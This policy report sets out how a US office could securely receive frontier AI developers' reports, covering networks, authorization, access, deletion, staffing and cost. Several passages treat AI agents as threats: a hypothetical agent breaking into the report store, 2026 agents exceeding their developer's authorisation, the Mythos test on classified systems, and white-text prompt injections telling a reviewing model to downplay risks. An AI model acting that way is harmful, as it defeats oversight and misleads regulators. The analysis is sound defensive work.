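The receiving body could also end up investigating a breach of its own systems. If a Larkfield agent broke into the report store, Larkfield might have to report the loss of control to the same body the agent had broken into. That body would need its own complete logs to check Larkfield's version of events. The account Larkfield uses to submit reports is also a risk, since the company's agents may help prepare the reports and could find the password. If the account could send reports but not open them, it would be of little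 use to an agent or a human thief.

### Comparing the cases

These cases became public because officials disclosed them, prosecutors brought charges or journalists found out. This section includes them because they resemble what could happen to a receiving body. Each type of failure has happened in a government office, and the cases provide a reasonable basis for judging what would have reduced the loss.

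An analyst can't use these cases alone to estimate how likely a store is to be breached in a given year. The analyst would also need to know how many comparable stores exist, how long each has operated safely, and how many breaches nobody noticed. Federal totals don't provide this information. The Office of Management and Budget counted 32,211 security incidents at federal agencies in fiscal 2023, 11 of them major, but the larger number includes many trivial events, and neither figure is limited to systems that hold companies' reports.

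The choice of controls in the table is a judgement made in hindsight, and an intruder blocked by one of them might have found another way in.

| Case | Type of failure | Loss or exposure | Control that would have limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical security tool, 2024 | New flaw in a remote-access device, and files still online after the programme lapsed | Security plans and data on 506,191 people, with no theft shown | Moving the files offline in July 2023 |
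| SEC filings, 2016 | Flaw in the section for test filings | Thousands of files, and at least $4.1 million in illegal profits | Keeping real results out of test filings |
| Bank regulator, 2023–2025 | Administrative account with access to many mailboxes | About 150,000 emails | Narrower access for the account, and alerts when it opened mailboxes |
| Federal courts, reported in 2025 | Known flaws left unrepaired, according to Politico | Sealed files, in unknown numbers | Prompt repairs, and more sealed files on isolated computers |
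| Snowden, 2012–2013 | Cleared administrator with very wide access | About 1.5 million documents, by the House committee's count | A second person's approval for bulk copying |
| Teixeira, 2022–2023 | Colleagues who saw warning signs and didn't report them | Hundreds of pages of classified material | Suspending his access after the first warning, and monitoring printing |
| AI agents, 2026 | Software that went beyond what its developer had authorised | Unauthorised access to a health insurance portal, and probing of US sites | No route from the internet to stored reports, and submission accounts that can't open them |

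## Designing the network and the report store

A report store with no route from the internet still has to receive documents that developers send over the internet. The receiving body can use two systems for this. Developers send files to a small intake system, which passes them to the store over a one-way link. Intruders who broke into the intake system would find only a few encrypted files that had not yet been transferred.

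### From Larkfield's server to deletion

Suppose Larkfield has just finished its quarterly summary. The report would go through eight steps:

1. A named Larkfield employee logs in to the intake system with a physical security key. Her computer encrypts the report so that only a machine inside the store can open it, and adds a digital signature to prove who sent it.
2. The intake system gives her a signed receipt with the time and the report's hash, a short code calculated from the file. If anyone alters even one character, the code no longer matches.
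3. The report crosses the one-way link to an isolated machine. That machine decrypts it, checks the hash, scans for malware and makes a plain copy without hidden programs. Staff read the copy and keep the original sealed.
4. A cleared reader assigns each part to a tier and moves any Secret passages to a classified network.
5. The store encrypts the rest with a key that it uses only for Larkfield.
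6. An analyst reads the report through a remote screen that shows her name on every page. The file never reaches her own computer.
7. If another office needs part of it, she prepares an extract and a colleague approves it. The store records who received it and when they must delete it.
8. On the deletion date, staff erase the file and destroy its encryption key, so that nobody can read the backup copies either.

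The hash would help settle a dispute over what Larkfield reported, because both sides could check their copies against the receipt. It can't show that the report was accurate.

Incident reports need another route, because an intruder inside Larkfield's network could read a report while the company's staff were writing it and learn what they had discovered. Each developer should therefore have a separate laptop for reporting incidents and a phone number that someone at the receiving body answers at any hour.

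### What each network can carry

| Network | Highest level | Best use | What the office needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified system with high-impact controls | CUI | Most company reports | Authorization to operate |
| SIPRNet | Secret | Serious weaknesses and comparisons of developers | Cleared staff, an approved room and encryption devices |
| Homeland Secure Data Network | Secret | Warnings to cleared state officials | The same, plus Homeland Security's agreement |
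| JWICS | Top Secret/SCI | Reports combined with intelligence | A SCIF, staff with SCI access and a sponsoring agency |

The U.S. Department of Commerce already has a classified network at its Washington headquarters that connects to SIPRNet, according to its *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Network A* (2023). NIST and the bureau that controls exports use this network. Users need more than a password to log in, and the department scans the network for weaknesses every week.

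Network A's sharing rules are too loose for developers' reports. According to the assessment, outside agencies don't have to check with Commerce before passing on personal or business information from the network, and foreign governments have direct access to some of it. The assessment also doesn't list proprietary business information among the data on the network. Commerce should reassess the network before storing any reports there, and should require its permission before anyone passes them on.

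The receiving body would itself have to control access to each report, whether it used SIPRNet or JWICS. An archived Defense Information Systems Agency page, *Secret IP*, describes SIPRNet as a joint, shared environment for which customers provide their own encryption devices. JWICS has hundreds of thousands of users, according to MeriTalk.

The Homeland Secure Data Network is a better choice for reaching the states, because many fusion centres already have it. In 2004 the Department of Homeland Security rushed to finish it in nine months because officials believed the Defense Department was about to cut off their access to SIPRNet. SIPRNet's manager later said there had been no such plan, according to Route Fifty's *Security issues trip up DHS info-sharing network* (2005). The department also ran a temporary Secret network for hundreds of state and local officials while it completed the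 permanent one, according to Washington Technology's *DHS rolls out new security network* (2005). A receiving body should get a host's terms in writing before it decides that it can't rely on a borrowed network and must build its own.

The store could also run in a government cloud region, a group of data centres that a cloud company reserves for public agencies. Amazon and Microsoft have separate regions for unclassified, Secret and Top Secret work. Using an existing region is quicker than building a data centre, and the company has already documented many of the security controls.

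But the big cloud companies have a stake in what the reports contain. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Google also develops frontier models. The receiving body should therefore keep the encryption keys on hardware that the cloud company can't open. Commerce also has reason to be cautious because in 2023 intruders linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the Commerce Secretary's email.

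### Moving information up and down

An office can send files to a more highly classified network through a data diode, typically a fibre-optic link with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. The higher network is allowed to hold less sensitive information, so the main danger is malware. The receiving end can't send back a request for a damaged file, so the office should send each file twice and compare the daily counts of files sent and received.

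Moving an analysis to a lower network is harder because someone has to confirm that it contains nothing classified above that network's level. A secret may be in a chart label, in a deleted sentence that the file still stores, or in the choice of subject. If the analyst suddenly asks Larkfield about one obscure component, her question could reveal that an intelligence agency has seen someone looking for a flaw in it.

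Two-way transfers go through a cross-domain guard, a system that passes only files that meet set rules. It can reject a file with the wrong marking or format, but it can't detect whether an innocent-looking sentence came from an intercepted message. A trained reviewer has to make that check, and may need to consult the agency that supplied the intelligence.

Keeping the intelligence in a separate annex avoids many of these reviews. The office can also agree on a short warning form in advance, with fields for the component, the repair and the deadline. A reviewer could check the form in minutes, while a five-page analysis might take days.

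### Getting permission to run the store

An unclassified federal system needs an authorization to operate before it holds real reports. The process has five main stages.

**Impact rating.** Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199 asks how much harm would follow if outsiders read the information, if someone altered it, or if staff couldn't reach it. Each answer is low, moderate or high, which correspond to limited, serious, and severe or catastrophic harm. A reasonable rating for the report store would be:

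**Confidentiality: high. Integrity: high. Availability: moderate.**

The system's overall rating is the highest of its three ratings, so this one would be high-impact. Availability could be rated moderate only if the office had another way to handle emergencies.

**Controls.** NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security measures, from background checks to encryption. Its standard set for a high-impact system has about 370 measures, compared with about 290 for a moderate-impact one. Two of the additions are especially useful for a report store. One requires the office to be able to prove who took certain actions, such as approving a transfer, and the other requires it to store its logs on a physically separate system.

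**Independent assessment.** Assessors who did not build the system check whether the controls work. They should try to open one company's reports with an account assigned to another company, and try to copy the whole store from an administrator's account.

**Authorization.** After reading the assessment, a senior official can approve the system, approve it with a list of repairs and their due dates, or refuse. For a report store, this official should not be the person responsible for opening it on time.

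Under continuous monitoring, staff keep scanning, repairing and retesting the system, and the authorizing official can withdraw approval. OPM let authorizations lapse before its breach, so the report store's rules should stop new submissions if its authorization expires.

NIST sets no standard duration for this work. The office can shorten the work by using a cloud service that already has federal approval at the high level, because the assessors can then accept much of the provider's evidence. They would still have to test the report store. Classified systems go through a similar process under separate national security rules.

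### Where to keep the full reports

The receiving body could hold every report in full, hold only summaries, or send its analysts to read the originals on developers' premises. The developer keeps its own copy in each case, so central storage adds another place where reports could be stolen.

| Design | Theft risk | Speed in an emergency | Developer's ability to alter the record |
|---|---|---|---|
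| Full reports held centrally | Highest, because one break-in could expose every company | Minutes | None after submission |
| Summaries held centrally | Lower, though a comparison of summaries could still be valuable | Minutes for the basic facts, longer for details | The summary is fixed, but the developer could change the evidence behind it |
| Originals read at the developer | Lowest for the government | Hours or days, and perhaps impossible if the developer's network is down | High, unless the office has recorded the originals' hashes |

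Reading documents on a company's premises has a precedent in nuclear regulation. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff often examine companies' supporting documents at a plant or through an electronic reading room. If they rely on a document for a licensing decision, the company has to submit it formally. This arrangement keeps the government's files small without letting a decision depend on documents that only the company holds.

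It would work badly for a report that an AI agent had escaped Larkfield's control. The agent might have altered the company's logs, or Larkfield might have shut down the network that held them. Analysts would also depend on the cooperation of a company they might be about to penalise.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would limit the choice by making developers file the required documents with the Under Secretary. It would leave more freedom over supporting evidence, such as experiment logs, training details and records of a break-in.

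The best arrangement is probably a mix of central and on-site storage. The office would hold the required reports centrally but ask for as little technical detail in them as the law allows. Larkfield would keep the supporting evidence and send the office only its hashes, so that an analyst who visited later could tell whether anyone had changed it. For the few records that officials might need within an hour, the office could hold encrypted copies that open only when two people supply separate keys, both kept offline.

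### Access, logs and deletion

Each company's reports should have their own encryption key and their own list of readers. The office should grant access to one document at a time, for a stated reason and until a stated date. An analyst studying Larkfield's incident would get the incident report and perhaps the last two quarterly summaries, but not the rest of the company's reports.

Limiting each analyst to one company's files would protect the reports better than a daily limit on downloads. With five very large developers, a store that kept two years of reports would hold about 60 documents. Under a limit of four documents a day, a thief who stole an analyst's password and security key could take the whole store in 15 days. If the analyst could open only one company's files, the thief would get at most 12.

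The office should still set a limit, because a limit gives someone time to notice a theft. Analysts should need a second person's approval to print or export anything, and administrators should be able to maintain the store without reading the reports in it. The analyst who compares developers will need wider access, but she can do that work on the classified network, and her wider access can end when she finishes.

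Another office should review the logs, since an administrator who copied reports could also delete the evidence. The store could send a copy of every log entry through a one-way link to the department's inspector general or central security team. Reviewers there would see who opened which file and when, but not what it contained. They should also get a list of each analyst's assignments to check the entries against.

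The office should agree on a deletion schedule with the National Archives before the first report arrives. Reasonable starting dates would be:

| Record | Delete | Keep longer if |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly risk summary | After two years | It is evidence in an investigation |
| Technical details of a weakness | 90 days after the developer confirms the repair | Another developer still has the same weakness |
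| Comparison of developers | When a newer one replaces it | Officials used it to justify an order |
| Receipts, hashes and access logs | After seven years | A dispute or inquiry is still open |

Keeping reports for two years is a compromise. The government usually has five years to seek a civil penalty, so deleting a report sooner could destroy evidence of a violation that nobody has noticed yet. But most reports will never become evidence, and each one kept adds to what a thief could take. If a lawsuit or freedom-of-information request stops deletion, staff should move the affected files to an offline system. Other agencies that received extracts need to delete them on the same dates.

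### The Mythos test and attacks by AI

At a hearing on AI and the economy on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours." Warner attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command. Rudd was not among the four witnesses listed in the official hearing notice, the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026).

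An unnamed US official confirmed that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive systems and that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said this didn't mean that Mythos could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* that the agencies were probing their own defences and that nobody has claimed that an outsider got in.

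Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner's remark in The Economist, later wrote that it would be a mistake to take it literally. He thought the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions", according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. He was inferring this, since the NSA hasn't published the test conditions.

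The public evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Warner's, that a leading model can quickly find flaws in classified systems with their owners' permission. It doesn't show whether Mythos started inside the networks or had to get in first. If Mythos started inside, isolation would still stop many attackers, but an attacker who got past the isolation through an employee or an infected file could move much faster than before.

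Other attackers may soon have similar tools, if they don't already. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders told the government that Mythos was "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, the Associated Press reported. They were arguing against restrictions on the model, but if they are right, keeping Mythos away from foreign users won't protect a report store. In *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026), the consultancy IANS recommends stronger segmentation, isolation and detection while organisations plan longer-term upgrades. Encrypting each company's reports separately also helps, because an intruder who finds one flaw still can't read everything.

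Finding flaws faster also means repairing them faster, and repairs can break systems. In November 2026 the NSA's classified network had intermittent outages, and the agency told staff at its headquarters to stagger their arrivals. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* that Clayton, the intelligence director, linked the outages to repairs in PHP, software that runs websites. According to CBS News' *"No indication" recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say*, Clayton told Congress that officials had no indication of outside attackers, and warned that older systems were becoming obsolete more quickly.

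Unnamed sources told Nextgov that most of the other outages that month, at airlines, banks and elsewhere, appeared to come from efforts to repair flaws quickly with AI. It isn't known whether AI found the PHP flaw, according to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026). Either way, a receiving body should test urgent repairs on a copy of the store and install them within days. It should also keep current incident reports on a separate offline computer, in case a repair shuts down the store during an emergency.

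### Letting AI models read the reports

A small office has good reasons to use AI models to read its reports. A model could detect that Larkfield's figures for computing power are inconsistent, or that three developers have described the same flaw in different words. Analysts could then spend their time on the important findings.

Models already run on classified networks. The Defense Department has agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI, and *Accrete deploys Argus into JWICS* (Intelligence Community News, 2026) reports the software company Accrete's announcement that it had deployed its Argus platform on the Top Secret network. The announcement is evidence that agencies allow such tools, but not that the tools read documents accurately.

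A model that could open every report would undo the separation between companies' reports. The model should have only the access of the analyst using it, and it should keep nothing when she finishes. It also needs to run on the office's own hardware, with no connection to the company that made it. Anything it writes from a Secret document is also Secret, even a single number.

Reports can also contain hidden instructions. Someone could use white text on a white page to tell the model to ignore a section or describe a risk as minor. The plain copy made at intake would remove some of these tricks, but not an instruction written as an ordinary sentence. The model should therefore not be able to send, delete or re-mark files, and the analyst should check its findings against the passages it cites. She should also read every incident report herself.

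The most capable models come from the companies that file the reports, which creates a conflict of interest. A model might assess its own developer's reports less critically, and one of those reports might describe how the same model had deceived its developer. The office should use models from at least two developers and never let a model assess a report about itself or a closely related model.

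It also shouldn't depend on a supplier that could cut off access. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA lost access to Mythos during Anthropic's dispute with the administration. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, would be a useful backup. It might be less capable, but no company could switch it off while the office was investigating that company's report.

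## A worked plan for a new receiving office

A new office would have to hire people, get them cleared, find a secure room and set up a report store all at once. The FRONTIER Act would give it 180 days to open confidential channels for reports. An office of 40 people could meet that deadline if it rented its report store and borrowed its classified room, at a first-year cost of roughly $11 million to $21 million. Getting all its own staff cleared would take about ten months.

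### What the bill requires and what it pays for

The bill text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July would give the Under Secretary 180 days to complete five tasks. Two are opening a channel for incident reports and another for developers' reports on catastrophic risk. The other three are issuing rules on safety frameworks, on licensing verifiers, and on which changes to a model or framework count as significant. The rules need public notice and comment, but the bill doesn't require them to be finished before the channels open.

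The reporting forms could cause a delay that the bill doesn't mention. The Paperwork Reduction Act normally requires two rounds of public comment, 90 days in total, before an agency puts the same questions to ten or more people. Any member of the public could report an incident under the bill, so the act probably applies. The office should request emergency approval in its first month. It should also give the public a separate system for submitting reports, so that a malicious file from a stranger never reaches the one that AI developers use.

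Some sensitive documents could arrive long before day 180. Developers must also send an unredacted copy of the report they publish with each new frontier model, and the bill sets no later start date for this duty. If Larkfield released a model a week after the bill became law, the office would receive the unredacted report with no secure place to store it. The office therefore needs a safe and an offline laptop from the start.

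Verifiers' assessments would come much later, because very large developers have a year to hire a verifier, starting when the Under Secretary licenses the first one with capacity to take a client. The bill exempts those assessments from freedom-of-information requests but has no such clause for incident reports and quarterly summaries, which would depend on the general exemptions.

The bill provides no start-up money and no power to pay specialists more than other federal employees. The office's only revenue would be a registration fee, which large developers would start paying after a year and which would cover only the cost of registration. The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan describes all nine sections, and none funds or staffs the office. But the Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary, so the office wouldn't have to wait for a Senate vote.

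The Great American AI Act draft, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June, was more generous. It would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI for three years and allowed higher pay for technical experts. But an authorisation only permits Congress to provide money later, and agencies usually can't start new activities under a stopgap budget. Obernolte's separate bill to put CAISI into law passed the House Science Committee in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's substitute text would give Commerce 60 days to establish the centre, but FRONTIER Act reports would go to a different office.

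No amended text of the FRONTIER Act is available to check for funding or hiring powers. In August, cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam wanted a September committee vote and new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Trahan's revision was still only an outline in late November. Lau and colleagues note that it would expand incident reporting. The same staff would then have more reports to handle.

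Commerce could cover some of the start-up costs itself. IFP suggests using the department's Nonrecurring Expenses Fund, which typically has tens of millions of dollars a year for one-time investments. The fund could pay for a store but is poorly suited to permanent salaries. IFP also suggests NIST's main research account of about $1.1 billion, roughly 70% of it flexible, though money meant for NIST's laboratories may not be available to an office outside NIST.

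### The assumptions

Twelve of the 40 staff need Top Secret clearances and SCI access: eight analysts, two security engineers, the Under Secretary and the head of security. Another twelve need Secret clearances: six analysts, three system administrators, two lawyers and an official who deals with the states. The remaining sixteen write rules, license verifiers and run the office. In the basic plan, all 40 are new hires without clearances, the SCIF belongs to another agency, and the store runs in an existing government cloud region.

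| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint the Under Secretary and advertise the posts | 30 days | Illustrative |
| Advert to conditional offer | 90 days | Illustrative, at the fast end of the usual three to six months for hiring |
| Offer to first day of unclassified work | 30 days | Illustrative; preliminary checks average 11 to 24 days |
| Secret clearance | 85 days | Official average, early 2026 |
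| Top Secret clearance | 148 days | Official average, early 2026 |
| SCI approval after the clearance | 30 days | Illustrative |
| Co-use agreement for a SCIF | 120 days | Illustrative |
| Build, test and authorise the store | 135 days | Illustrative |
| Rehearse with developers | 15 days | Illustrative |

### Month by month

Clearance processing starts with the conditional offers at the end of month four. Until the new staff arrive, about eight people lent by other parts of Commerce do the work.

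| Month | People | Store and reports | Rooms and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Under Secretary and start-up team arrive | The team sets up a safe and an offline laptop | Lawyers start the rules and request emergency approval of the forms |
| 2 | The office advertises 40 posts | Engineers choose a cloud region and rate the system | The office looks for a SCIF host and an SCI sponsor |
| 3 | Managers interview candidates | Engineers build the intake system and store | The office publishes proposed rules |
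| 4 | Candidates get conditional offers and apply for clearances | Outside assessors start testing | The public comments on the rules |
| 5 | New staff start unclassified work | Engineers repair what the assessors found | The co-use agreement takes effect |
| 6 | Analysts practise on invented reports | An official authorises the store, developers rehearse, and it opens on day 180 | The office issues final rules |
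| 7 | Secret clearances arrive around day 205 | Real incident reports may arrive | Analysts start using Secret safes |
| 8 | Managers replace candidates who withdrew | Staff restore the store from a backup | The office reviews verifiers' applications |
| 9 | Top Secret clearances arrive around day 268 | Developers send their first quarterly summaries | Security staff rehearse in the SCIF |
| 10 | SCI approvals arrive around day 298 | Analysts compare the summaries | Analysts read intelligence in the SCIF |
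| 11 | The office rehearses a night-time incident | Outsiders test the store again | Managers review the co-use agreement |
| 12 | Managers decide which posts to add | Second summaries and any redacted parts of safety frameworks arrive | The office prepares to collect registration fees |

With five developers, the office would receive only about ten quarterly summaries in its first year, plus any incident reports. The first months would therefore be a good time to find faults in the store, before it holds much worth stealing.

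### The steps that set the dates

The opening date depends on the store, and this schedule leaves no spare time for it. If assessors find a serious flaw in month five, the office will miss day 180 or open with a flawed system. A safer fallback is to accept encrypted drives by courier and open them on the offline laptop until engineers repair the store. Officials should agree on this fallback with developers in advance.

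Top Secret clearances determine when the whole office is ready:

**30 days to advertise + 90 to make offers + 148 for clearances + 30 for SCI approval = day 298**

If hiring takes six months instead of three, readiness slips from day 298 to day 388. Even day 298 is probably too early for the last person, because the official average leaves out the slowest tenth of cases. If each of the twelve candidates has a one-in-ten chance of being in that group, there is about a 72% chance that at least one will be.

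In another version of the plan, clearances take twice as long, and the office borrows six of its twelve SCI readers and six of its twelve Secret readers from other agencies. The borrowed staff arrive on day 90, which is also an illustrative figure.

| | Basic plan | Clearances take twice as long | Half the cleared staff borrowed | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store opens | Day 180 | Day 180 | Day 180 | Day 180 |
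| Cleared readers on that day | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| First cleared reader | Day 205 | Day 290 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| First reading of SCI | Day 298 | Day 446 | Day 150 | Day 150 |
| All 24 cleared | Day 298 | Day 446 | Day 298 | Day 446 |

The basic plan meets the legal deadline, but the store would be open for 25 days before anyone on the staff held a Secret clearance. If clearances took twice as long, that gap would grow to 110 days. Interim Secret clearances could shorten it, but the office can't count on getting them. Borrowing cleared readers provides twelve of them on opening day, although it doesn't bring forward the date when all 24 people are cleared. It is worth arranging before the office advertises any posts.

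### What the first year would cost

The staff cost in this table comes from IFP's published estimate of about $350,000 per technical post, including overheads. The other figures are illustrative, and an office should replace them with written quotes before asking Congress for money.

| Item, in millions of dollars | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 staff | 8.2 | 14.0 | Seven months at IFP's rate, or a full year if paid loans and contractors fill the posts from the start |
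| Store in an existing cloud region | 2.0 | 5.0 | Illustrative |
| Borrowed SCIF | 0.1 | 0.5 | Illustrative |
| Classified network connection | 0.2 | 0.5 | Illustrative |
| Background investigations and outside security tests | 0.6 | 1.1 | Illustrative |
| **Total** | **11.1** | **21.1** | |

Staff account for two-thirds to three-quarters of the total, so mistakes in the other figures have less effect on it. If every illustrative cost doubled, the range would be about $14 million to $28 million. The low figure assumes that other offices keep paying the start-up team, but it still exceeds CAISI's entire $10 million appropriation. From the second year, salaries and overheads alone would cost $14 million.

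### Three ways to set up the office

Commerce could build everything new, start with an unclassified store and borrow the classified parts, or place the office inside an agency that already has secure rooms and networks. The second column below shows the basic plan with half the cleared staff borrowed. Staff costs and clearance times are the same for all three arrangements, and the other times and costs are illustrative.

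| | Build everything new | Start unclassified and borrow | Join an equipped agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year cost | $17–37 million | $11–21 million | $10–19 million |
| Store opens | Day 395 | Day 180 | Day 120 |
| First reading of SCI | Day 570 | Day 150 | Day 60 |
| All 24 cleared | Day 298 | Day 298 | Day 298 |
| Who could withdraw staff or space | Nobody outside Commerce | The lending agencies | The host agency |

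The new-build column is based on a year to build the store and 18 months to build the SCIF, with work on both starting on day 30. The store would cost $6 million to $15 million, the SCIF $1.5 million to $4 million, and the classified network $1 million to $3 million. The office would miss the legal deadline by seven months, and its SCI readers would have their clearances for nine months before the SCIF was ready.

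An equipped agency could open the store soonest because it already has a suitable system and would only need to add a separate section for the reports. I assume it would also supply half the cleared staff. But joining such an agency saves only $1 million to $2 million compared with borrowing, so cost is a weak reason to choose it.

Congress might choose the NSA as a receiving agency. A bill that Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced on 10 November would require developers to show the NSA their models before release, along with information about training and safety tests. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that each review could last 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and that a developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. If the NSA had too few cleared reviewers, a developer could therefore release a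 model that the government had not checked.

Under Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, incident reports would go to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems offered to other people and excludes incidents during structured testing. A Homeland Security office built around the bill would therefore learn little about the internal research that the FRONTIER Act's quarterly summaries are meant to cover.

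A host's main mission could also take over the office's work. The NSA looks for weaknesses in foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, and developers may fear that it would keep a flaw they reported for its own use. Its staff are used to classified work and might mark as Secret reports that engineers and state officials need to read. A host may also have no AI experts to spare. House Republicans have proposed a pilot programme to bring AI specialists into CISA from laboratories, universities and companies, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

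Borrowing readers from other agencies creates a milder version of the same problem. Every cleared reader would be on loan from day 180 to day 205, and everyone who could read intelligence alongside the reports would be on loan until day 298. Their home agencies would still control their promotions. Most would probably know more about cybersecurity than about training AI models, so the office could catch network flaws but miss a misleading automation figure.

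Starting unclassified and borrowing cleared staff is still the best arrangement, because it meets the deadline and the office can end the loans as its own staff get their clearances. The loan agreements should give the Under Secretary sole control of the borrowed employees' work, require lenders to give 90 days' notice before recalling anyone, and forbid the employees to take reports or notes back to the lender. Each borrowed analyst should work with an uncleared AI specialist on the unclassified parts of a report.

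The AI Incident Reporting Act, also before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), would let the Secretary work with other agencies to receive and analyse reports, which could make these loans easier. The FRONTIER Act's reporting section has no such clause, so Commerce should record why each borrowed reader needs to know what a report contains.

### A readiness checklist

An auditor should test the office as well as read its policies. One useful test is to phone the incident number at 9 p.m. without warning and time how long a cleared analyst takes to open a mock report.

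| Question | Evidence to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| How many cleared people can read a report tonight? | The duty roster, current clearance records and the result of an unannounced call | The roster includes people on leave or awaiting clearance |
| When did outsiders last test the store? | The testers' full report and proof of each repair | The testers helped build it, or could not try the administrators' accounts |
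| May the store hold real reports? | The signed authorization to operate, its expiry date and the list of unfinished repairs | Reports arrived before the signature |
| How much could one stolen account open? | A live test with an analyst's account chosen at random | The account opens several companies' reports |
| Can the office tell who read a document? | A complete access history for one report, from logs held outside the office | Administrators can change or delete the logs |
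| Would staff notice a theft? | The time they took to detect a test copy of invented reports | Nobody noticed until the tester told them |
| Can staff use the SCIF at the weekend? | The accreditation letter, the signed co-use agreement and a Saturday visit | Access depends on a verbal promise |
| Who decides what to classify? | Written authority, the tier rules and a sample of marked reports | Nearly everything is in one tier |
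| Does the office delete reports on time? | A list of files past their deletion date, with reasons | The list is long, or nobody can produce it |
| Can it warn a developer quickly? | A timed exercise that ends with an unclassified repair notice | The notice waits days for another agency's approval |
| Can its analysts challenge a developer's figures? | Their comments on a test report with planted errors | They find the security errors but miss the AI ones |
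| How much does it depend on lenders? | Loan agreements and a plan for losing each lender's staff | One agency's recall would leave no SCI readers |

Even if the answers to the other questions are good, the office shouldn't accept real reports if the store lacks a valid authorization, if administrators can alter its logs, or if no cleared person is on call. If the legal deadline arrives before the problem is fixed, the office should use the courier and the offline laptop in the meantime.
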